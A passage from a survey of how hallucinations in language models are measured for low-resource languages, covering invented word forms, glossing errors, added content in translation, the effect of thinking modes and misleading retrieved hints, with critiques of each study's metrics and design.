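The examples in the prompt also affect how often a model abstains. GPT-5.4 gave no answer for 9.9% of items when the prompt had no examples and for 4.7% when it had ten. The rate fell from 9.0% to almost zero for ALLaM-7B and from 5.1% to almost zero for Jais-70B, but rose from 6.8% to 11.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Reda and colleagues picked the examples at random from a separate pool. If 12.9% of a pool is null, ten random examples will include no null item about a quarter of the time, and a model given only valid forms may follow that pattern. Setting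 a fixed number of null examples and using the same ones for every model removes this source of variation.

### How scoring can reward extra forms

YallaMorph's main score is any-match accuracy, which counts an item as correct if at least one of the model's forms is correct. This suits the few items that have several correct forms, but it also rewards guessing, because the extra forms that Jais-8B often gave did not lower its score.

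Precision is the share of a model's forms that are correct, so it falls when the model adds wrong forms. Recall is the share of the correct forms that the model found, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose every item has one correct form. One model offers a single guess per item and is right 60% of the time, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 60%. Another offers three different guesses per item, which include the correct form 70% of the time. Its recall is 70%, but its precision is about 23% and its F1 is 35%.

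| | One guess | Three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Any-match accuracy | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The second model scores higher on any-match accuracy, although more than three-quarters of the forms it produces are wrong. The first model is far more useful to someone who doesn't know the language well enough to pick out the right form.

In YallaMorph, Reda and colleagues ran each model's output through a morphological analyser and gave credit if any of the forms belonged to the right lemma and part of speech. With Arabic instructions, Jais-8B earned this credit on 70.9% of items and Jais-70B on 59.1%. However, Jais-8B produced a fully correct form for only 2.3% of items, compared with 8.2% for Jais-70B. Reda and colleagues attribute part of Jais-8B's high score to its tendency to give several forms.

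F1 can't replace a separate score for null items because it gives no credit for a correct abstention. A null item has no correct form to find, so recall stays the same whether the model abstains or invents a form, although an invented form lowers precision. This may be why GPT-5.4's F1 of 54.4% is higher than its any-match accuracy of 51.9%, even though it failed on most null items.

Counting answers unrelated to the question also helps. With English instructions and no examples, Jais-8B answered *kitāb*, "book", for 30,085 unrelated items. Fanar-27B, another model built for Arabic, sometimes gave the three letters that open a chapter of the Quran. Both outputs are valid Arabic, so a word-list check would accept the first and might accept the second. Listing each model's most frequent answers quickly reveals such default answers.

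### Size, family and reasoning in the YallaMorph results

Jais-8B and Jais-70B belong to the same family, so comparing them gives the best evidence on the effect of model size. With English instructions and ten examples, the larger model was more accurate (9.1% against 3.4%) and gave several forms for fewer items (1.1% against 27.2%). Both models almost never abstained, and size had no visible effect on null items. This evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of models from one developer, and the two may differ in training as well as size.

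Model family made a larger difference than size. Fanar-27B scored 21.5%, more than twice as much as the larger Jais-70B, although both target Arabic. The general models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 51.9% and 49.7%. These models are unrelated, so comparing them doesn't show why one does better than another.

The results can't show how reasoning affects performance. Reda and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and limited output to 256 tokens, which would have left little room for hidden reasoning if it counted towards the limit. They list no reasoning setting for GPT-5.4 in their appendix, and they instructed the models not to give any reasoning. The 12.5% score on null items should therefore not be cited as the result of either a reasoning model or a standard one.

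### Invented words in Irish translations

In free text, the evaluator has to find the invented words before checking them. *Synthetic Fluency* (Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2025) did this for translations from English into Irish, which it treats as low-resource because Irish makes up so little of the available training data. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both standard models, translated two articles about technology and a TED talk on synthetic life. The researchers counted the nouns and verbs in the translations that do not exist in Irish and judged whether each followed the language's rules for building words.

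| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 21 | 52 |
| Per 1,000 tokens | 0.86 | 2.14 |
| Followed Irish word formation | 15 (71%) | 21 (40%) |
| Broke the rules | 6 | 31 |

For "we sequenced", GPT-4o added a correct past-tense ending to the Irish noun *sraith*, "series", and correctly changed its first consonant. This produced *shraitheamar*, the past tense of a verb that does not exist. GPT-4o mini translated "windmill" as *gaothmhoill*, which joins the words for "wind" and "delay". It also translated "you know" as *aknowimid*, apparently from the English "acknowledge", although the traditional Irish alphabet has no *k*.

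The smaller model invented two and a half times as many words as GPT-4o, mostly because it produced five times as many that break the rules. It produced only 1.4 times as many well-formed ones. A learner of Irish could spot *aknowimid*, but *shraitheamar* looks right, and only someone who knows the vocabulary or checks a dictionary will notice it. A larger model's inventions may therefore be fewer but harder to detect, so a study should count well-formed and malformed inventions separately.

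The rates per 1,000 tokens apply to technical texts, not to Irish translation in general. Castilho and colleagues chose these texts because they were likely to trigger invented words, after general news produced none in a pilot. They also left out adjectives and adverbs. The prompt asked the models to translate every word except names, and if a word stayed in English, a second prompt told the model to translate the whole text again, including that word. This ruled out leaving a technical term in English, which is often the right choice when a model can't produce the correct Irish one. A fair test would record how often each model leaves a word untranslated, and would not prompt it again.

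The reported rates are consistent with dividing by the 24,194 tokens of the test texts, which are the same for both models. This denominator is a strength of the study because a rate based on the tokens each model generated would depend on the model's tokenizer and the length of its translation.

Dictionaries also have gaps, and a missing word may be a sensible coinage, so a speaker should review each one before it counts as an error. Editors constantly add terms to Ireland's national terminology database, and Castilho and colleagues found three words invented by GPT-4o that were reasonable attempts at Irish words for terms with no official translation, including *fótamhicreagraf* for "photomicrograph".

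The comparison gives some evidence about the effect of size, because the two models come from one company and have related designs. It isn't a clean test, because the researchers split the talk into three parts for GPT-4o mini only, which tended to stop partway through long texts. Neither model had a thinking mode, so the study provides no evidence about reasoning. Detecting added content in translations, unlike detecting invented words, requires a comparison with the source text.

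### Glosses and segments in languages with very little data

Linguists who document endangered languages split each word into morphemes, its smallest meaningful parts, and write a label called a gloss under each one. In Tsez, a language of the Caucasus, *kidbeqor* becomes *kid-qor*, glossed as "girl" and a code for the case ending. Glossing by hand is slow, so researchers train models to do it. A false gloss can then enter a language's permanent record, which few people can check.

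*CWoMP* (Alper, Rice and colleagues, 2026) measured how often GlossLM, a model trained for this task, produced an "illegal" gloss, meaning one that never occurs in the training data for that language. The table shows these rates beside the amount of training data. The last column, also from the paper, gives the average share of correct morphemes in a test sentence that are also missing from the training data.

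| Language | Training sentences | Illegal glosses | Correct morphemes missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 31 | 44.84% | 44.6% |
| Lezgi | 701 | 7.07% | 6.4% |
| Natugu | 791 | 5.31% | 4.2% |
| Nyangbo | 2,100 | 0.42% | 2.1% |
| Tsez | 3,558 | 0.95% | 0.7% |
| Uspanteko | 9,774 | 4.02% | 6.9% |
| Arapaho | 39,501 | 4.48% | 4.3% |

The overall rate was 4.27%, but this mostly reflects Arapaho, which makes up about three-quarters of the test sentences. The average is 9.6% when each of the seven languages is weighted equally. Reporting only the overall rate would hide the result for Gitksan, which has by far the least data.

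The last two columns are close for most languages, which casts doubt on the illegal rate as a measure of hallucination. If nearly half of the correct Gitksan morphemes are missing from 31 training sentences, even a perfect model would have to produce many glosses outside the list. The comparison is only approximate, because the last column also counts familiar glosses attached to unfamiliar spellings. But GlossLM did get some unseen glosses right. For example, it correctly glossed the Gitksan loanword *police*, probably because the word also appears in the English translation the model receives.

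Only 10.1% of GlossLM's morpheme glosses for Gitksan were correct, so many of the illegal ones were probably real errors. To find out how many, an evaluator has to compare each illegal gloss with the reference answer and report wrong ones separately from correct ones. Spelling variants of grammatical codes need their own category. For example, in one Tsez sentence GlossLM wrote PST.UW instead of PST.UNW, which a linguist can fix in seconds.

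Alper and colleagues built CWoMP to choose morphemes only from a fixed list, so its illegal rate is zero. Yet only 11.1% of its Gitksan glosses were correct, barely more than GlossLM's. When the right morpheme was not on the list, CWoMP chose a wrong one from it. Adding the missing morphemes raised its accuracy to 14.8%. Preventing invalid output does not ensure correct output, so a low illegal rate means little without an accuracy score.

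GlossLM and CWoMP are specialised models, and their results don't apply to general language models. *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (Ginn, Tjuatja and colleagues, 2026) tested three general models by giving each ten similar examples from the training data. When the models split Tsez sentences into morphemes, they often changed the text. For one sentence, Qwen3-0.6B invented a word meaning "khan" and dropped two of the words it had to analyse.

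| Model | Thinking | Sentences with at least one wrong character | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | on | 79.9% | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | off | 98.0% | 0.46 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | off | 98.4% | 0.38 |

The character error rate is the number of character changes needed to correct the text, relative to its length. The two measures rank the models in opposite orders because Qwen3-0.6B altered fewer sentences but made much larger errors. As with answer-level and token-level rates, a study should report both.

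Qwen3-0.6B was the only model with thinking on. It was also the smallest and came from a different developer than the other two, so its high character error rate doesn't show whether thinking helped or hurt. Ginn and colleagues suspect that tokenization caused many of the errors, since models that read text in multi-letter pieces may struggle to copy an unfamiliar word letter by letter.

An evaluator who repeats this test should compare the output with the reference segmentation, not the original sentence. In the *kidbeqor* example, the correct answer drops two letters because linguists often write the underlying form of a morpheme. An evaluator who compared it with the original sentence would count that correct answer as an invention.

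### Made-up words

A model can get a real word right by remembering it, so researchers use made-up words to test whether it can apply a rule. The psychologist Jean Berko introduced the method in 1958 by showing children a drawing of a "wug" and asking what two of them are called. Because made-up words aren't in any dictionary, the researcher has to derive the expected form from the rules of the language.

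*Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023), an early application of such tests to language models, evaluated ChatGPT in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. ChatGPT did much worse in Tamil than in English and German. It produced no correct Tamil forms when the prompt contained one example or none.

In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) compared six models with 160 native speakers of Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. They made up 30 nouns for each language, such as *rospital* in English and *troplema* in Spanish, by changing the first consonant of a real word, and asked for the plural of each. Apart from BERT, an older model that failed almost completely, the models did about as well as people. Four of them got every Spanish plural right. Catalan was the hardest language for the models,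 though not for people.

Human answers are a useful check on the answer key. English speakers gave the expected plural only 84.8% of the time. Some wrote *sungi* as the plural of *sungus*, by analogy with *fungus* and *fungi*, which counted as wrong under the key. Models made the same "error". A model's answer that differs from the key is not clearly invalid when many native speakers also disagree with the key.

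Pantelidou and colleagues conclude that the size of a language's community predicts model accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar. Their argument relies heavily on Greek, which is more complex than Catalan by their measure but has more speakers, and the models scored better in it. However, the difference in scores between Greek and Catalan was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), and four languages are too few to separate the effects of community size and complexity. They have stronger evidence that the models did worse in Catalan than in Spanish, a significant difference between two languages with similar complexity scores.

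Plurals are also an easy case. Turkish and Finnish speakers can build a long word by adding several endings in a row. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Circi et al., 2025) tested models including GPT-4 and Gemini on such words. The models performed worst on made-up roots, and their performance fell sharply as the words became more complex. A model that forms simple plurals accurately may therefore still fail to inflect a language with long words.

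Both studies compare different models, but neither isolates the effect of size or reasoning. Pantelidou and colleagues used the free versions of most chatbots through their websites, where an evaluator has little control over the settings.

### Word forms with thinking switched on and off

Two recent studies switched thinking on and off in tasks that partly resemble word-form tests. *SyntaxBench* (2026) covers operations on individual characters, such as checking whether a string contains a given letter. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it. Thinking made little difference for Gemma4-31B. *SyntaxBench* attributes the losses to changes in answer format on tasks the models could already do. This matters for word-form tests too, because an exact comparison marks a correct form wrong if the model adds a stray character.

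The languages in *IndicIFEval* (2026) are more relevant here, but its task is less so. It tests whether models follow program-verifiable instructions in 14 Indian languages. Thinking raised the scores of most Qwen3 models by about 5 to 8 points but made almost no difference to the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B. The same model did very badly in the Tsez test, which suggests that its small size was a bigger problem there than its thinking mode.

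Neither study tests whether models can produce an inflected form, and a model can follow an instruction correctly while using invented words. The results therefore don't show whether thinking makes a model more or less likely to invent them. A chain of thought could help the model recall that *maktab* has no feminine before it answers. It could also lead the model to abandon a correct "IMPOSSIBLE" or to produce several candidates and include them all in its answer.

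YallaMorph's items could settle this for Arabic if an evaluator ran one model in both modes with a much higher output limit. Transition ratios for the null items would show how often thinking leads the model to abstain correctly and how often it leads the model to invent a form. The evaluator would also need these ratios for the valid items, because a model that abstains more often in thinking mode would improve on null items but lose correct forms on valid ones. Comparing the number of forms per answer in the two modes would show whether thinking also leads to surplus forms.

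## Testing translations for added and invented content

Unlike the invented Irish words, content added to a translation can be detected only by comparing the translation with the source text. Evaluators need rules about which additions to count, because translators sometimes add words for good reasons.

### How language models changed the errors

Older translation programs were trained only to translate, using large collections of sentences paired with their translations. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) studied both these programs and ChatGPT in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, covering more than 100 translation directions (English to Tamil and Tamil to English count as two).

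The older programs came from the M2M-100 family, which handles 100 languages. Their two main faults were detached translations, which were fluent but had little or no connection to the source, and translations that repeated the same words over and over. The table shows the percentage of translations into and out of English that had either fault.

| Model | Parameters | Low-resource, average | Low-resource, median | Mid-resource, average | High-resource, average |
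|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.35% | 0.57% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| M2M small | 418 million | 15.20% | 2.86% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 1.42% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 11.22% | 2.19% | 0.03% | 0.00% |

The low-resource averages are much higher than the medians because a few translation directions with very high rates account for most of the errors. Larger M2M models hallucinated less on average, but SMaLL100, the smallest model, hallucinated far less than any of them in low-resource directions, so size alone doesn't determine the rate. SMaLL100's developers trained it to imitate the largest M2M model, gave every language pair equal weight, and changed the model's design, so it's unclear which of these choices helped.

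The models also hallucinated more when translating out of English. The medium model's average rate was 4.1% out of English and 2.3% into it. A test that covers only translation into English, for which readers are easiest to find, would miss many of the errors.

Guerreiro and colleagues could not measure ChatGPT in the same way, because their detector needs access to a model's internal calculations. Instead, they made small changes to English sentences, such as misspelling a word, and counted how often a reasonable translation became nearly worthless. ChatGPT failed on 0.06% of sentences for low-resource languages and 0.18% for mid-resource ones. The largest M2M model failed on 0.30% for low-resource languages and 0.02% for mid-resource ones. The test used only sentences that every model had translated fairly well before the change, so the true rates in low-resource languages may be higher.

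ChatGPT also failed in different ways, such as writing in the wrong language, adding text or not translating at all. In one case, it replied that there was no way to translate an English sentence into Vietnamese. Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers asked again, which is another reason to sample each sentence several times.

### The types of error

Two later studies supply most of the categories for language models. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates output that ignores the instruction, such as text in the wrong language, from output that departs from the source. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), by Vasileva and Sim of the translation company Language Weaver, sorts extra content by its share of the output and also describes refusals and explanations.

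| Type | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Detached output | A fluent text about something else | Hallucination |
| Added content | "I got a box" becomes "I bought a box on Tmall", a Chinese shopping site | Hallucination and overgeneration |
| Wrong target language | Spanish when the user asked for Portuguese | Separately, since the content may be faithful |
| Untranslated text | An English paraphrase of an English source | Separately |
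| Repetition | One word repeated dozens of times | Separately, as garbled text |
| Refusal | An apology for not translating a swear word | Abstention |
| Commentary | "Certainly! Here is a possible translation" | Overgeneration |
| Helpful explanation | "NSW" becomes "New South Wales" | Not an error |

The last column applies the definitions of hallucination, overgeneration and abstention used so far, but the two studies count some types differently. Vasileva and Sim class refusals as detached output, which would make a model that often refuses look as if it often fabricates. Wu and colleagues count wrong-language output and repetition as hallucinations. Neither scheme has a category for invented words, so a test in a low-resource language should add one.

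### Telling fabrication from helpful explanation

Human translators often state what the source only implies, a practice called explicitation. Vasileva and Sim found that some recent language models do the same. One translated "A&E", the British abbreviation for a hospital's accident and emergency department, as the full Italian term for an emergency room. Another turned "Al's was around the corner" into the Italian for "Al's shop was around the corner". Both translations add words that make the text easier for an Italian reader to understand.

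A fabrication can be plausible. One English sentence called "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" a threat to peace without naming a country, and the Dutch translation added that the programme was North Korea's.

One way to separate added from invented content is to ask whether the extra words follow from the source and common knowledge. In a sentence about a hospital, "A&E" has only one likely meaning, whereas "its" could refer to several countries. The rest of the article might show which country is meant, so annotators should see the whole document. They also need a label for unclear cases. Vasileva and Sim could not decide whether "keeping our fingers crossed" justifies adding "and hoping" to the translation.

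Two detectors were tested. The first is a quality model trained on about 850,000 rated translations and then on artificial examples of overgeneration. The second, CheckAlign, matches the words of a translation with those of the source and flags any run of two or more unmatched words.

CheckAlign did well on obvious errors. In a set of 4,901 translations from a public contest, it found all 54 overgenerations, and 89% of its flags were correct. But the test was easy, because the bad examples came from the lowest-rated translations and the good ones had perfect ratings.

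Small additions were much harder to detect. In 197 translations from English into Italian, 22 contained an addition of this kind.

| | Quality model | CheckAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Additions found | 4 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| False alarms | 0 of 175 | 59 of 175 |

Each of the five additions that CheckAlign missed was a single word, such as the Italian for "breathtaking" in a description of a sea view. Only three of its 59 false alarms flagged helpful explanations. Many of the others came from ordinary differences between the languages, such as when the English word "get" needed three words in Italian.

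A false-alarm rate of 34% makes CheckAlign unsuitable for estimating how often a model adds content. If 10 of 1,000 translations contained a small addition, CheckAlign would find about 8 of them and also flag about 330 good translations. It could still reduce the number of translations a person has to read.

All these tests used well-resourced languages. Vasileva and Sim expect word matching to work less well in low-resource languages, and Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024) describe the same weakness in earlier detectors of translation hallucinations.

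### Why HalloMTBench rates are so high

Wu and colleagues built HalloMTBench, a test of hallucination in translation, entirely from English sentences that had already caused models to hallucinate. To find them, they had four models translate 370,000 sentences for each of 11 target languages, which produced about 16 million translations. Three other language models checked the results, and linguists reviewed every translation that at least two of them flagged as a hallucination. The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, or about one in every 3,000 translations.

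Wu and colleagues tested 17 models on these sentences. Most had hallucination rates between 33% and 58%, with GPT-4o-mini the lowest at 33.2%. The exception was Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, at 84.0%.

These rates don't reflect everyday use, because every sentence in the test had already made at least one model fail. In the original 16 million translations, the rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at only about 0.24%. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones.

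The rates are better suited to comparing models on difficult sentences, though the ranking may also be biased. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had two of the three lowest rates, both served as judges and may have been lenient towards their own translations.

The judges' reported accuracy does not remove this concern, because it was measured only on the 5,435 translations that had already passed both the judges and the linguists. On these, the judges agreed with the linguists on 93.7% of additions and nearly all other errors. The check therefore provides little evidence about the errors that the judges missed the first time, and none about how often they flag a good translation.

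HalloMTBench is more informative about the kinds of error models make. In its dataset, 68.8% of Qwen3-Max's hallucinations were added content, and 69.2% of GPT-4o-mini's were in the wrong language. Models often confused languages that are related or share a script, writing Spanish instead of Portuguese or Chinese instead of Japanese. A low-resource language related to a larger one could have the same problem, but Wu and colleagues describe all 11 languages in the benchmark as high-resource.

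Related languages also make wrong-language errors hard to score, because a short text can be correct in both. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to translate a line about small arms, with two dates, into Japanese. Wu and colleagues label the output Chinese, but the same characters are also correct Japanese. For short texts, an evaluator should ask a speaker whether the output is acceptable in the target language instead of using a program to identify the language.

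### Translation with thinking on and off

The HalloMTBench results cover DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. V3's wrong-language errors were mainly in Arabic, while R1 had a failure rate of 87.9% in Vietnamese. Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models mix languages more. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the two models also differ in other post-training and the test sentences were chosen for causing failures.

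Other studies compared the same model with and without reasoning, but they measured overall translation quality. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on translating sentences from WMT24++, a public translation test, from English into nine languages. It scored the results with XCOMET-XL, a program that predicts how people would rate a translation (higher is better).

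| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Largest loss from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A Reasoning | 77.3 | 78.3 | 2.6 (Farsi) |
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.1 | 80.4 | 0.9 (Russian and Chinese) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 | 78.7 | 8.9 (Chinese) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 79.9 | 2.8 (Arabic) |

Reasoning lowered the score in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and language. The exception was Claude 4 Opus in Farsi, which scored 81.5 with reasoning and 81.0 without. Many of the losses were small; in Hindi, three of the four models lost 0.6 points or less.

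By contrast, Burkert and colleagues found that reasoning reliably improved translation in their 30-language test. The two studies used different test material, and because their results conflict, neither is a sound basis for a general rule.

Rajaee and colleagues suggest that reasoning failed to help because the models rarely reconsidered their translations. They counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively" in the chains of thought as signs of a second attempt. Command A Reasoning averaged 1.56 of these words per text, and the other three models averaged about 0.1 or less. Counting two English words is a rough measure, since a model can revise a translation without using either.

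They then trained a model on reasoning that drafts a translation, corrects its meaning, improves its fluency and produces a final version. This gave better translations than ordinary training on translations. The kind of reasoning a model learns may therefore matter more than whether it reasons at all.

*LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) tested six sizes of Qwen3 with thinking switched on and off. The models translated English sentences from FLORES-200, a standard multilingual test set, into ten languages. The table shows the scores for three of them on MetricX, another program that predicts human ratings. Its scores run from 0 to 25, and lower is better.

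| Parameters | Kazakh, on | Kazakh, off | Lithuanian, on | Lithuanian, off | French, on | French, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23.61 | 22.26 | 24.50 | 23.78 | 9.03 | 8.52 |
| 1.7 billion | 23.41 | 23.54 | 21.70 | 21.56 | 4.80 | 4.44 |
| 4 billion | 16.02 | 16.37 | 15.69 | 15.45 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
| 8 billion | 11.68 | 11.76 | 11.51 | 11.30 | 2.59 | 2.49 |
| 14 billion | 8.87 | 8.84 | 8.78 | 8.45 | 2.26 | 2.12 |
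| 32 billion | 9.54 | 8.39 | 8.41 | 7.58 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

Across the ten languages, scores with thinking on and off usually differed by less than 0.5 points. Model size mattered far more. With thinking off, the score for Kazakh improved from 22.26 with the smallest model to 8.39 with the largest.

The differences were small except in the largest model, where thinking made translations 1.15 points worse in Kazakh and 0.83 points worse in Lithuanian but left French almost unchanged. This might mean that thinking does more harm in languages with less text, but the pattern doesn't appear in the models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the study classifies Lithuanian as high-resource. Answers cut off by the 3,500-token limit on thinking could also lower a score.

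Zebaze and colleagues also tested reasoning training on Xhosa, which they do call low-resource. They trained versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to either translate directly or write an explanation of the translation first. All versions learned from the same English sentences and Xhosa translations, so this is a fairly clean test of the effect of learning to reason. The versions that explained first did worse by about 0.5 MetricX points.

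Chains of thought that contained draft translations did improve the score, by up to 2 MetricX points compared with direct training. Most of that gain seems to have come from the drafts, some of which were better than the original Xhosa translations. When the researchers kept the best translation of each sentence and trained a model to produce it directly, it did better still.

### Rambling by early reasoning models

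Reasoning models can also add text that isn't part of the translation. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs*, found this most often in an early version of QwQ-32B. They asked it to translate a short Chinese phrase about a great scientist into English. The model wrote several lines about the task, then gave a paragraph on the purpose of science and the importance of humility as its "final translation".

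Chen and colleagues manually checked 100 outputs from each model for departures from the instructions or redundant text. They found these problems in roughly 3% to 10% of the reasoning models' outputs. The task was translating ambiguous sentences between Chinese and English, so the figures don't apply to low-resource languages.

QwQ's automatic scores also suggest that its translations contain extra text. On English to German, it scored 80.0 on COMET, which estimates how well a translation preserves meaning, compared with 68.4 for GPT-4o. On BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, it scored 10.0, compared with 21.7 for GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues attribute the low BLEU to more varied wording. Extra text would also lower BLEU, because most of the added words would not appear in the reference. An evaluator can tell these two causes apart by comparing the length of each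 final translation with that of its source.

The average output lengths in the study cannot show whether the translations contain added content. QwQ produced 624 tokens per sentence and GPT-4o produced 42, but a reasoning model's count includes its chain of thought, which the user may never see.

Rambling may also be specific to certain models. In *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to classify errors in German-to-English translations. Output that was not a translation made up 0.08% of DeepSeek-R1's errors and 0.09% of DeepSeek-V3's. These are percentages of errors, not of translations, but they give no sign that R1 rambled more than V3.

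### Misleading context

Some translation systems search for background information and add it to the prompt, a method called retrieval. *Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when that information is wrong. It uses idioms because a model often needs to be told what an idiom means. The Finnish phrase *kankkulan kaivoon*, for example, literally means "to Kankkula's well" but is used to mean "down the drain".

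For each idiom, the researchers gave the model either no hint, the correct meaning, the correct meaning with its words out of order, the literal translation, a distorted literal translation or the opposite meaning. For the Finnish phrase, the opposite meaning was "to good use". They used 200 examples in each of ten translation directions, eight of them into English. GPT-4o-mini scored each translation from 0 to 3 for how faithfully it conveyed the idiom's meaning. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-8B.

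| Hint | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct meaning | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct meaning, words out of order | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Literal translation | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Distorted literal translation | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Thinking made the model slightly better when there was no hint and worse when the hint was misleading. Some chains of thought contradicted the false hint, but the final translation still followed it. Sun and colleagues describe this as rationalising instead of reasoning.

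The study classes Hindi and Persian as low-resource because they have little parallel text. In translations from Hindi, the opposite meaning reduced the score from 1.3 to 0.6 with thinking off and from 1.3 to 0.1 with it on. This is one of the few direct tests of thinking that include a low-resource language. However, the translations were into English, so they can't show whether thinking leads a model to write invalid Hindi.

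The researchers also measured how often a hint's content appeared in a translation only after they supplied the hint. For Qwen2.5-7B, a standard model, this happened more often with lower-resource languages. When the hint had the opposite meaning, the rate was 74% from Hindi and 68% from French. When the hint was correct, it was 85% from Hindi and 67% from French. The model probably knew fewer Hindi idioms, so it relied more on the hint.

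After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to ignore false hints, its score for Hindi with opposite-meaning hints rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the same as with no hint, but its score with correct hints fell from 2.1 to 1.7. A test of retrieval therefore needs both correct and incorrect hints, because a model that ignored every hint would seem robust if all of them were wrong.

### Why a quality score is not a hallucination rate

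XCOMET and MetricX rate each translation as a whole, and researchers then average the ratings. The average doesn't show what went wrong or how often. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.3 for Chinese without reasoning and 70.4 with it. Reasoning could have caused this drop by making every translation 8.9 points worse through clumsy wording, or by making about 11% of them worthless and leaving the rest unchanged. Only the second case would suggest a serious problem with detached or wrong-language output.

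A quality score combines additions with omissions, mistranslations and awkward style, so a model that stopped adding content but began leaving out difficult phrases could keep the same score.

COMET can also miss fluent errors entirely. In the idiom test, giving Qwen2.5-7B the opposite of an idiom's meaning lowered its average faithfulness from 1.2 to 0.8, yet its average COMET score rose from 65.3 to 66.4. Sun and colleagues also had three linguists grade some of the translations made without hints. For Finnish, the linguists' grades had a correlation of 0.42 with COMET scores and 0.92 with GPT-4o-mini's grades. Idioms are unusually hard for COMET, but a fabricated detail in an otherwise good translation presents a similar problem.

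The small differences that Zebaze and colleagues found therefore don't show that thinking leaves the hallucination rate unchanged, and the lower scores in Rajaee and colleagues' test don't show that thinking makes models fabricate more.

### What a direct test would count

A direct test would have one model translate ordinary text into a low-resource language with thinking on and off, and have people mark the errors. The marking could follow two existing datasets. In *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked the exact hallucinated words in 350,959 samples across 38 language pairs. In *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked omissions as well as hallucinations in 18 translation directions. *OTTAWA* (2024), which uses the HalOmi data, reports that annotators rated each error as small, partial or full, and that the languages include Kashmiri,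 Manipuri and Yoruba.

For each mode, the evaluator would report the percentage of translations with each of these:

- fabricated content, with small additions separate from fully detached output
- invented words or forbidden inflections
- text in the wrong language, or left untranslated
- a refusal
- commentary around the translation
- omitted content
- helpful explanations, which are not errors but which a detector may confuse with fabrication

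The list of errors should include omissions because a model can avoid adding content by translating less. The evaluator should also report transition ratios, counting a translation as correct if it contains nothing fabricated. Annotators should not know whether a translation was produced in reasoning or standard mode.

The number of sentences needed depends on how common the errors are. At 0.24%, the highest rate for any text length in the HalloMTBench source data, 1,000 translations would contain two or three hallucinations, too few to compare two modes. At 2%, close to the median for the largest M2M model in low-resource directions, they would contain about 20. A trial with a few hundred sentences can show which case applies. If errors are rare, the evaluator can add a set of difficult sentences, but should report its results separately from those for ordinary text.

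The test should also cover more than one language. Dale and colleagues found that conclusions about detectors drawn from a single language pair mostly did not hold across the 18 translation directions they tested. The effect of thinking may vary just as much.

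## Testing answers and conversation for unsupported claims

Evaluators can always check a translation against its source, but an answer to a question may not have one, so they use two set-ups. In the first, the model has to answer from a text it is given, such as an encyclopedia article, which tests for faithfulness errors. In the second, the model answers from memory, and the evaluator compares the answer with a reference that the model did not see.

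The same answer can pass when a model is given a background paragraph and fail when it must answer from memory. Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, used an Armenian question set that includes a question about where the 1980 Summer Olympics took place. The reference answer is Tallinn, but the host city was Moscow, and Tallinn hosted only the sailing. Each question comes with a background paragraph, so "Tallinn" may be faithful to that paragraph, but it is false as an answer from memory.

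### Answering from a supplied text

Thoresen and Smart gave their five models the text. They built their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, as follows:

1. They started from MultiWikiQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles in which each answer appears word for word in the article. Each language has 4,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rewrote each correct answer into a plausible false one by changing a fact, a date or a number. A random setting controlled how obvious the error was, and most errors were subtle.
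3. GPT-5-mini also marked the characters it had changed. Every token that overlapped a change received the label "unsupported", and all other tokens received the label "supported".
4. For each language, they trained a small classifier, mmBERT-small, on the correct and false answers together.
5. The five models answered the 1,000 test questions, and the classifier labelled each token of their answers.

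The table gives the token-level rate first and the answer-level rate second.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3% / 7% | 9% / 17% | 17% / 52% | 36% / 60% |
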